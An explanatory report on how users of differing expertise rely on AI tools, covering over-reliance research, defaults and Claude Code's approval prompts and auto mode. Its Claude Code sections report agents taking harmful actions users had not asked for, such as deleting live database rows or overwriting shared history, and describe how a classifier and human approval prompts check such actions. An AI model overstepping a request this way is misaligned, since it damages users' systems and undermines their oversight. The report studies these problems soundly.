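# How Novices and Experts Use the Same AI Tool Differently, and What This Means for Settings and Oversight

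## What it means for people to use the same AI tool differently

People often use the same AI tool differently depending on their skill, their job, or how far along they are in a task. They ask it for different things, read its answers differently, and check them more or less closely. Tool designers therefore have to decide whether everyone should get the same settings. Organisations that rely on staff to catch an AI system's mistakes, such as hospitals and software firms, have to decide which staff can do this.

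A family doctor and a person with no medical training may look at the same photograph of a skin condition, with the same AI diagnosis and plain-English explanation, and use the explanation differently. The doctor checks it against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while the lay person uses it to form one. This account comes from Orson Xu, who led dermatology experiments on both groups and is quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that for a less experienced user, the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". The experiments recorded diagnoses and confidence ratings, so Xu's account of how people think is an inference from those results.

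### Appropriation

Researchers were studying how a tool's effects depend on the way people use it long before chatbots. In 1985, researchers at the University of Minnesota began to study group decision support systems, software that gives a committee shared idea lists, voting and similar aids. Designers hoped these systems would improve decisions, but early results were mixed. *Use of group decision support systems as an appropriation process* (Poole and DeSanctis, 1989) proposed adaptive structuration theory as an explanation. The theory holds that outcomes depend on how people actively use a technology, not on the technology as a direct cause. *Capturing the Complexity in Advanced Technology Use* (DeSanctis and Poole, 1994) then distinguished the structures a technology provides, such as a voting procedure, from those that emerge as people use it.

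DeSanctis, Poole and colleagues (2008) call the way a group takes up a system "appropriation". In *The Minnesota GDSS Research Project*, which looks back on twenty years of the project, they distinguish a system's features from its spirit, the general values its designers built it around. A group appropriates the system faithfully when its use fits the spirit, and ironically when it uses the features in ways that go against it. For instance, the designers may have wanted careful discussion, while the group uses the voting tool to get through the agenda faster. A very restrictive system tends to produce faithful use but adapts badly to circumstances, whereas a looser one leaves room for both improvisation and ironic use. A chatbot with an empty text box is near the loose end. A member who knows the system well may teach the others, or may use that knowledge to manipulate them.

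Dourish, in *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies*, uses "appropriation" more broadly, for how people adopt a technology, adapt it and work it into what they do. That includes changing its settings and using it for purposes its designers never planned. In one of his cases, a group of engineers designing a bridge had to file their documents under an official scheme of categories. They wrote their own conventions onto printed copies of the scheme, which made filing workable for them but could make a document harder for someone in another building to find years later. Dourish also argues that people need to see how a system works and what their actions will lead to before they can make it work for them.

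In *Designing for Appropriation*, Dix (2007) gives everyday examples of improvisation, such as people opening paint tins with screwdrivers and emailing themselves web links instead of bookmarking them. He takes this as a sign that users have made a tool their own. He makes an exception for safety-critical systems, where people may need to operate the system exactly as its designers intended, and there he recommends telling users what a control is for. Suppose one member of an office logs in each morning and everyone else works under that login. This may do no harm if the login exists for security and nobody leaves the machine unattended, but it defeats the purpose if the login exists to tailor the system to each person. Users can't know which purpose the login serves unless somebody has told them.

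Appropriation theory gives reason to expect that people will use the same AI tool in different ways. It does not establish whether a particular use goes well, since someone can use the tool exactly as its designers intended and still follow a wrong answer.

### Kinds of expertise

"Novice" can mean at least three things. A person may lack domain expertise, or skill in the subject of the task, such as dermatology or data analysis. They may lack tool experience because they have rarely used this particular AI tool. Or they may lack general AI literacy, a working knowledge of how such systems behave, such as knowing that a language model can write a fluent, confident-sounding answer that is false.

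Subject knowledge, experience with a tool and AI literacy often don't go together. A senior engineer with twenty years of Java experience might use a coding assistant every day and now ask it her first question about Rust, a language she has never written. Her tool experience and AI literacy are high. She knows to run the code before trusting it, and she can judge whether the overall design makes sense. But she can't tell at a glance whether the assistant has used a Rust feature correctly, and a second-year student who writes Rust would be a better judge of that. Software that relied on her job title or hours of use would classify her as an expert. A dermatologist opening a diagnostic chatbot for the first time has the opposite profile, with expert knowledge of the subject but no experience with the tool. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025)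 accordingly treats lay participants' experience of skin disease and their experience of working with AI as separate variables in its statistical models.

How people respond to an AI tool may also depend on how skilled they believe they are. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave participants a series of personal finance decisions and randomly assigned them an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The selective adviser made people who rated their own expertise highly more willing to accept the advice they did get, but tended to have the opposite effect on people who rated themselves low. The researchers withheld advice at random and kept its quality equal, so better advice cannot explain the difference. However, they measured expertise only by self-assessment, so a confident amateur would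 count as an expert.

In this report, "novice" and "expert" refer to domain expertise unless otherwise noted. Evidence about experts is limited. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured how well people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them studied lay people or crowd workers.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers on automation described two opposite ways of going wrong long before language models. Parasuraman and Riley called them misuse and disuse in 1997, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts. The current terms are over-reliance, following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance, rejecting it when it is right. As rates:

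- over-reliance = wrong AI answers that the user follows ÷ all wrong AI answers
- under-reliance = right AI answers that the user rejects ÷ all right AI answers

Deference is a tendency to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong. More deference lowers under-reliance and raises over-reliance.

An invented example shows why both rates are necessary. Ana and Ben each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with the same AI tool, which is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Because each question has only two possible answers, a person who rejects the tool's wrong answer gets the question right.

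| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed (of 80) | 76 | 62 |
| Wrong AI answers followed (of 20) | 16 | 2 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 22.5% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 10% |
| Correct final answers | 80 | 80 |

Ana and Ben have the same accuracy, but a setting that warns users to double-check would affect them differently. It could prevent up to 16 errors for Ana but only two for Ben, who already rejects 18 correct answers, so the warning may well cause him more errors than it prevents. A setting that makes the AI more persuasive has the reverse effect. It could lead Ben to accept up to 18 more correct answers and Ana at most four, and Ana would probably also accept some of the few wrong answers she now rejects.

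In the question-answering teams of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), one strong team under-relied on its AI partners, one weak team over-relied, and middling teams struck the best balance. How often people follow the AI overall reveals little about whether they follow it at the right times. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only the wrong answers, but 33.3% if they override only right ones. Even so, accuracy was the most common measure that Raees and Papangelis found, used in 16 of the 22 papers, compared with 13 for over-reliance and eight for under-reliance.

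Studies also differ in which cases they count. If a user and the AI independently reach the same wrong answer, the plain definition counts this as over-reliance, even though the AI did not change the user's mind. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore computes both rates only over cases in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found ten papers that use a related approach, measuring how often users who started wrong switched to right advice and how often users who started right rejected wrong advice. These narrower measures isolate the effect of the advice much better, but they require users to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and people who ask a chatbot a question often have not done so. Figures based on the plain definition also cannot be compared with figures based on the narrower measures.

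Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the narrower measures with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then could revise each answer after seeing an AI system's answer and its cited sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When they had been wrong and the AI right, they did not adopt its answer in 61 of 171 cases, and when they had been right and the AI wrong, they gave up their own answer in 17 of 48, roughly 35% each.

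The physicians also judged whether the citations supported the AI's answer. When they saw support, they adopted correct advice in 77% of cases, compared with 34% when they saw none. But when their own answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in only 35% of cases when they saw support, compared with 92% when they saw none. The last two figures rest on 23 and 25 decisions, and supporting citations were not randomly assigned, so these results don't establish that the citations caused the differences. Still, the pattern illustrates a risk of any feature that makes an AI answer look better supported, because people may follow more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

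### The vocabulary of settings and oversight

A coding assistant works as an agent when it takes actions, such as running code, as well as answering questions. Its default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. For example, it might explain each change in a sentence and ask before deleting a file. A request to allow one action is an approval prompt. A preset is a named bundle of settings that the user chooses in one step. A "learner" preset, for instance, might combine longer explanations with more approval prompts. A detail control changes only how much explanation, reasoning or progress information the assistant shows. Customisation is open-ended and includes standing instructions ("write the tests first") and rules about which commands the agent may run without asking.

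Either the user or the software can change a tool's settings. In user-set configuration, the user changes them, and the research literature calls such tools "adaptable". In adaptive configuration, the software changes its own settings based on what it infers about the user or the task. For example, an adaptive assistant might shorten its explanations after a user has skipped ten in a row, but it would need some way to tell whether the user knows the material or is just in a hurry.

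The best setting may change even for one person within an afternoon, as work moves through task phases such as exploring, planning, producing and reviewing. The senior engineer may want several rough suggestions while she explores Rust, then a line-by-line account of every change when she reviews the result.

Oversight is a person's ability to notice that an AI system is going wrong, and to correct or stop it. Over-reliance directly affects whether they notice. If the AI that Ana and Ben use deteriorates until it is wrong on 50 questions out of 100, and their habits stay the same, Ana's accuracy falls from 80% to about 58%. Ben's rises slightly, to about 84%, because he is better at catching wrong answers than at accepting right ones. An employer who had looked only at their equal scores before the AI got worse would have had no reason to prefer Ben as the overseer. Settings also matter.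 *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists frictionless interfaces among the things that can give users the impression that oversight is unnecessary.

### Three competing answers

One way to handle these differences is to give everyone a single well-tested default, which requires nothing of users and keeps the tool's behaviour consistent. Another is to let users choose through presets, detail controls and customisation, since they know what they are trying to do. The third is to have the tool adapt to the user's skill or the task phase, so that nobody has to find the right menu.

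Which of these is best depends largely on questions of fact. One default may serve both novices and experts if they make the same kind of reliance error and differ only in degree. But if they err in opposite directions, as Ana and Ben do, a single default that reduces one group's mistakes will increase the other's. User-set configuration helps only if people change their settings and judge their own skill well enough to choose sensibly. Dix expected only a small subset of users to write scripts, even where scripting was easy. Adaptive configuration depends on software that can recognise skill from what people type and click, quickly enough to detect when the engineer switches from Java to Rust. For oversight, the open question is which kind of experience, if any, makes a person better at catching an AI system's errors.

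## The case for one tested default

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and their users' files, gives the example of a coding agent that asks its user for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. To answer properly, the user would have to work out what the script does. An experienced programmer could do that, though probably not for forty such requests in an afternoon, and a beginner couldn't do it at all.

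Supporters of a single default argue that settings and prompts require decisions that take expertise, which most users either lack or would rather use on their own work. These decisions also tend to come up in the middle of a task, when users want the answer that gets them back to it fastest. The tool's maker can decide once, with time and data, and can test one configuration far more thoroughly than many. Ten on/off settings produce 1,024 combinations, too many to run a large study of each. Supporters can accept that users differ and still hold that a well-tested default will serve nearly all of them better than the settings they would choose themselves.

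### How strongly defaults steer people

A maker's choice of default matters because many people keep it. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts a case from 2001 in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, against 50% when it was not. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, covering 73,675 people. In an opt-out version, the option applies unless people decline it. On average, opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no.

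The results behind that average varied a lot. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect. Effects were larger in studies where the default seemed to carry a recommendation or to represent the status quo. The effort of switching made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Two raters also had to judge from the study designs which mechanism was at work.

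Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which can inflate a pooled average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they advise caution about the test. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a later collection of more than 200 studies of nudges, the wider family of techniques that includes defaults. They found no evidence of an effect after correcting for publication bias. Their analysis combines many kinds of nudge, so it doesn't show that defaults fail, but it is a reason not to count on 27 points in any particular case.

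Defaults may also matter less to people who already know what they want. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest this but did not have the data to test it. In *When a Nudge Isn't Enough*, a savings default did not increase saving among low-income tax filers, apparently in part because they already had plans for their refunds.

Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, found that defaults (preselected options) and similar nudges had more effect on people with less knowledge of the subject, less numerical skill or lower socioeconomic status. These people therefore benefited most from good defaults and were harmed most by bad ones. If the same holds for AI tools, novices will probably keep whatever default the maker picks, while experts are more likely to change it. The maker would then have more reason to test the default carefully.

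### How Claude Code's approval prompts worked, and what replaced them

In August 2026, Anthropic changed an important default in Claude Code, its agent that reads, writes and runs code on a developer's machine, and published a good deal of data about the change.

Under the old default, now called Manual mode, the user described a task and Claude chose a series of actions. Claude could read project files freely, but the software displayed an approval prompt before most actions that would edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or reach the network. The user could allow the action once, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two alternatives for users who found this tiresome. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes work to configure, or switch on a bypass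 mode that removed nearly all checks.

The replacement, auto mode, handles each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, mostly go ahead without review.
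3. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block the action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approval.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts come back.

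Auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on individual and small-team plans on 14 August. By late November it was the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The classifier treats a risky command differently from a harmless one but applies the same standard rules to a first-year student and an engineer with twenty years' experience, so nearly everyone has the same default.

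### What users had done with the prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show inattention, because if 97 of every 100 proposed actions are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. It also reports that users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Users evidently do push back when they are shown something they can judge. But people turn down plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design, so the gap between the two rejection rates doesn't measure inattention either.

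Settings files show that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. About 62% of users had at some point switched on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

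The 62% figure includes both sensible and reckless choices. A developer who tells the tool to stop asking about one harmless test command has configured it well. Still, the figures suggest that many users had already abandoned the old default, often for settings nobody had tested. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking, and some accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and that tools shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

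### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, since only the displayed text had changed.

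The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other two cells of this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring every command to pass both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped on its own.

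The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random. If it didn't, people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the swap, and part of the drop would reflect differences between people rather than fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) independently found a similar trend in code review, where reviewers tended over time to approve a larger share of the code agents submitted, with less scrutiny. Among reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points, 65% became more lenient and 35% became stricter.

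The experiment has serious limits. None of the testers was protecting anything of their own, and a person paid to complete a session has little reason to stop and investigate. A developer working on her company's customer database might look harder, and she would know which commands were out of place. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published no breakdown by experience, so the results don't show whether skilled programmers did better than 13.6%. It also didn't report how often testers rejected safe commands. For auto mode, an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff put the rate of needless blocks at 0.4%.

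Anthropic examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade the harm in each. A harmful production-level action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But Anthropic did not assign users to a mode, and in March it had advised against relying on auto mode in place of careful review for high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions would have included more production work and so more opportunities for production-level harm, however carefully people reviewed. This explanation fits less well with the fact that Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

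A smaller independent experiment gives a less lopsided result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another left the decisions to an automated review, and a third wrote rules in advance. The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated review. Individual approval therefore blocked about six points more than the automated review, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

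Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, probably too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic describes, and the prompts concerned everyday matters such as spending money and sending messages. Approval prompts may work tolerably well when they are few and users understand what they are approving, but a long coding session often meets neither condition. Even with few prompts about familiar matters, participants often made poor choices mid-task. Those who wrote rules mostly set them to "ask", and 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in their group did so because a person approved them at the time.

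### Whom an average can hide

A default that does better on average may still do worse for some people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 53 of Anthropic's testers were careful experts who caught 50 of their 53 dangerous commands (94%), while the other 1,000 testers caught 93 (9%). The overall rate would still be 13.6%, and nobody would suspect from it that the experts existed. The disagreement counts limit how much worse auto mode could have done than such a group. It allowed only six of the commands that testers rejected, so it must have blocked at least 44 of the experts' 53, or 83%, which would be worse than their own 94% but not disastrous. This limit applies only to these testers and commands, and may not hold for people working on systems they know well.

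Anthropic had already named a group of this kind when it described auto mode in March. It wrote that the change was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. It had tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history. The 52 cases included some that an employee had spotted and refused. The August announcement doesn't contradict the March assessment, because it made its comparison with "an average user clicking through prompts".

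The same person may also review carefully one day and carelessly the next. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners check an agent depends on how much they trust it, how important the task is, how much time they have and what could go wrong. Someone who clicks through prompts on a weekend project may read every line before changing a payment system.

### The reasoning-effort episode

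Earlier in 2026, a different default in Claude Code, the effort setting, had caused similar trouble. This setting controls how long the model reasons. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses up more of the user's allowance. In February the default was high, and some users complained that Claude thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Internal tests of medium effort showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March the company made medium the default and explained why in a message in the product.

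Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". Users had told the company they would rather start with more reasoning and turn it down for simple tasks.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that the complaints came largely from developers and heavy users. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks" in a widely shared analysis that appears to be hers. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed parts of the analysis but said that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Team and Enterprise customers, which would have given different groups different defaults. At the time, Claude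 Code users could raise the effort level themselves, but Pro subscribers using the desktop app or Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not change the default.

It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the default. Between 26 March and 10 April, a bug also made Claude discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. One critic Nolan quotes, a research manager at Microsoft, had already set effort to the maximum and still found the work sloppy. The majority who stayed on medium may have done so because it suited them or because they took it as the company's recommendation, and a count of unchanged settings can't show which.

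Another fault came in April, when Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests run after the release included one on which performance fell by 3%. The company withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it. A default can pass all its maker's tests and still fail on work those tests left out. Users with unusual or difficult tasks are the most likely to encounter such failures.

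### What stays adjustable

Users can override Anthropic's default, auto mode, by leaving it with a keystroke or making every session start in Manual mode. When the default changed in August, Anthropic left pinned defaults alone and showed some users who had chosen another mode a one-time question about switching. Administrators can set the starting mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in Manual mode unless somebody chooses otherwise. Users can also stay in auto mode and add a human checkpoint for chosen actions, such as sending code to a shared repository.

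For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. An experienced engineer can follow this advice, but a beginner may not recognise that a command affects a production system, and so not know when to switch away from the default.

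## The case for presets, detail controls and customisation

Two people ask a chatbot to summarise the same rental contract. One is comparing ten flats and wants to know which contracts are worth reading properly. The other is about to sign and needs to hear about every unusual clause. Both know what they want the summary for, but their requests may be identical, so the chatbot has no basis for choosing which summary to give, however thoroughly its maker tests the default.

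This is the main argument for user-set configuration, and it gets stronger when needs change partway through a task. The senior engineer who is learning Rust knows when she has moved from exploring to reviewing, and a visible control lets her adjust the setting at once. She can also predict what the control will do. If she has set explanations to "short", she knows why they are short and how to lengthen them. If the software had shortened them itself, she would have to guess whether it had classed her as an expert, classed the code change as trivial, or left something out.

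The maker can build and test the options while the user picks the one that fits the job, so supporters don't need to claim that users design settings better than makers.

### From training wheels to two-version software

Much of the research behind this position began with word processors. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers took a commercial word processor and disabled functions that new users seldom need but that can lead them into errors. Such a system aims to spare new users the consequences of certain common mistakes, as Catrambone and Carroll (1987) explain in *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration*. The "training wheels" version made learning more efficient in two experiments, one on learning by doing and one on learning "by the book". McGrenere, Baecker and Booth (2002) report in *An Evaluation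 of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software* that beginners using this version finished tasks faster and with fewer errors than beginners using the full version. Because the designers chose which functions to block, the result supports giving beginners a good preset more than it supports letting them choose their own settings.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman developed a related idea, the layered interface, in which software starts with a small set of functions and users move up to richer layers when ready. By 2007, designers had built versions with two to eight layers, but most evaluations were qualitative, so they give little idea of how much the layers helped. Fixed layers can also frustrate users. McGrenere and colleagues cite preliminary research in which users who lacked even one function had to move up a whole layer to get it.

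People don't all need the same small set of functions, either. *Simplified User Interfaces for Complex Software* describes a study of 53 Microsoft Word users who varied greatly in how many features they used and how many options they wanted. Most would not have chosen a word processor with only the functions they already used, partly because they wanted to discover new ones.

McGrenere and colleagues therefore let each person build a small personal interface for Word 2000 and keep the full one. The personal interface started with only six functions. Users added whatever else they wanted and could switch between the two interfaces with one click. Twenty people used the prototype for their own work for four weeks. Of the 19 with complete logs, 14 spent at least half their word-processing time in the personal interface, and nine spent at least three-quarters. They had added nearly all the functions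 they used regularly.

Participants also reported that they could navigate the menus and learn the software better than with ordinary Word 2000, whose menus hid items the user hadn't picked recently. However, everyone tried the versions in the same order. The two versions also differed in how many functions they displayed as well as in who controlled the display, so people may have liked seeing fewer functions, whoever chose them. The study excluded novices.

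*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, by Findlater and McGrenere, reports a laboratory study of 27 people using a fixed menu, a user-set one and an adaptive one. Each menu gave four items a special place at the top. In the fixed menu these items never changed, in the user-set menu the participant chose them, and in the adaptive menu the software promoted items the participant had used often or recently. The fixed menu was significantly faster than the adaptive one. The user-set menu was faster than the adaptive one only under certain conditions, but most participants preferred it overall. On speed, the study supports a good default at least as much as it supports user choice.

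### Personality and style presets

AI products now offer presets for how a model talks. ChatGPT added selectable personalities with the release of GPT-5, as Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *From Fixed to Flexible*. Such a preset typically works by adding written instructions to the conversation. It changes the model's tone, warmth and formality but gives it no new knowledge. A user who picks a "blunt expert" needs to understand that the setting makes the model blunter but no more expert. The preset fails when the user takes a confident or friendly manner as a sign that the answer is right.

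Jayasiriwardene and colleagues tested how people set a chatbot's personality when they can keep changing it. Sixty participants had three conversations, about a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team project. Before each conversation, they set eight five-point sliders for traits such as engagement, decency, neuroticism and "serviceability" (roughly, how helpful the agent is). They could then move one slider after each of six turns. The software turned the slider positions into written descriptions and sent these to the model with every message.

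People wanted different personalities for different tasks, and they disagreed about which personality suited the same task. By the end of the deadline conversation, 46.7% had settled on a lively, sociable partner and 38.3% on a quiet assistant with little personality beyond being helpful. A single default would have suited one of these groups less well. But a quarter of the participants reported that the sliders had little effect, and one found it hard to imagine how the settings would combine. Seven asked for ready-made personalities they could adjust.

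Participants trusted the chatbot more (3.85 on a five-point scale) than they had trusted automated agents in general before the study (3.57). This doesn't show that control increases trust. No group used a chatbot with a fixed personality, and people may trust a chatbot they have just enjoyed using more than they trust automated agents in general. The researchers also didn't test whether the chatbot's advice deserved the extra trust.

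### Controls for length, effort and progress

A length control changes how much the model writes, while an effort control, such as Claude Code's, changes how much it reasons. Users have to distinguish the two because an answer's length doesn't show how much reasoning went into it. A length limit can make the model leave out an important exception. Problems caused by low effort are harder to see, because the user gets a fluent answer and can't tell whether more reasoning would have changed it.

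Agents need another kind of detail control, because they may work for many minutes before they produce anything. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2026, first released in 2025), Shome, Krishnan and Das watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial ones, Operator and Manus. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Manus showed a detailed log of its actions, while Operator had a sparser chat window.

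Some participants wanted to see only the final result. One said of the output, "It's just too much to take." Others wanted progress updates so that they could supervise the agent and feel confident in it. The logs served neither group well because they gave routine steps and important milestones the same dense formatting. A switch between "more" and "less" would not fix this. Shome and colleagues recommend showing the milestones and collapsing routine actions, which users could expand if they wanted. They cite three participants for each preference, which shows that preferences differ but not how common each one is.

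Hiding progress can also hide a failure. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Someone who chooses to see only the final result needs to know that a silent agent may be stuck.

### Standing instructions and project rule files

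Presets and sliders limit users to the options the maker thought of. Standing instructions let them write their own, such as "use British spelling", "I'm a nurse, so skip the basics" or "ask before you assume". The software includes these in later conversations, so the user doesn't have to repeat them.

People need to know where their standing instructions rank to use them well. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy with the model developer's core rules at the top, instructions from the company that runs the product below them, and the user's own instructions lower still. The company's instructions usually sit in a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's messages. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. Nine system prompts that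 Anthropic has published averaged about 11,700 characters, or several pages of text that a user's instruction must not contradict. Many other companies keep theirs secret, so a user whose instruction has no effect may be unable to find out why.

The company can also change the system prompt that underlies a user's instructions. In July 2025, xAI repeatedly edited the prompt for a feature of its chatbot Grok within a week, adding and removing guidance on political incorrectness, humour and independence from its owner's views. Even if the system prompt stays the same, an instruction can stop suiting what the user asks. If someone writes "never more than three sentences" while clearing their email, that instruction may still apply a month later when they ask whether two medicines are safe together.

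Coding agents let whole teams share standing instructions through project rule files, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`. These text files are stored with the code and cover how to run the tests, which conventions to follow and which folders to leave alone. Users need to understand that the model treats the file as guidance. A line that says "never touch the live database" makes the mistake less likely, but only a permission rule that the software enforces, or a restriction on the database itself, can block access.

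Rule files fail when they go out of date or contradict each other. They can also fail because they apply to people who didn't write them. If an experienced team writes "don't explain routine changes", a trainee who joins later won't get those explanations either, and may not know that the file exists.

How much of this control do people want? Neumann and colleagues explained system prompts to 109 people, most of whom used AI at least weekly, and asked what influence they would like over them. About 79% wanted some, but few wanted to write the whole thing:

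| Preferred form of influence | People (of 109) |
|---|---|
| Set their own preferences, without writing a prompt from scratch | 22 |
| Choose among preset options | 16 |
| Let the prompt adapt automatically | 15 |
| Edit without restriction | 9 |

The remaining respondents chose other forms of influence, wanted none, or only wanted to know how the prompt worked. One explained, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI". The answers support structured choices over an empty text box, though only one fewer person chose automatic adaptation than presets. The survey respondents didn't try any of the options, so the results can't show which would have helped.

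### When AI proposes the controls

Another approach is to have an AI model choose which controls to display and let the user adjust them. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) describes Atelier, an image editor built this way. A user might type "make the leaves pop". One call to the model selects suitable editing operations, and a second proposes starting values. The user sees two controls, "Leaf contrast" and "Crisp detail", and can drag them, open them to adjust the individual settings underneath, or discard them. The controls stay on the canvas, so the user can return to them later or apply them to another part of the picture.

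Twelve people, six who rated themselves intermediate and six professional, edited one photograph with these proposals and another in the same editor without them, choosing every control themselves. Eleven preferred the version with AI proposals, and the twelfth had no preference. They didn't finish faster with the proposals, but they made 26 manual adjustments a minute instead of 11, and on average accepted only 35% of the proposals unchanged. They also felt less in control, rating it 5.25 on a seven-point scale with the proposals and 5.83 without. Being able to change a proposal didn't necessarily help them understand why the software had made it. One professional said he got "a little hooked" on the suggestions and used his brain less.

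The two groups also differed in how mentally demanding they found the work. These are their average ratings, on a seven-point scale:

| | User chose the controls | AI proposed the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate (6 people) | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| Professional (6 people) | 2.33 | 2.83 |

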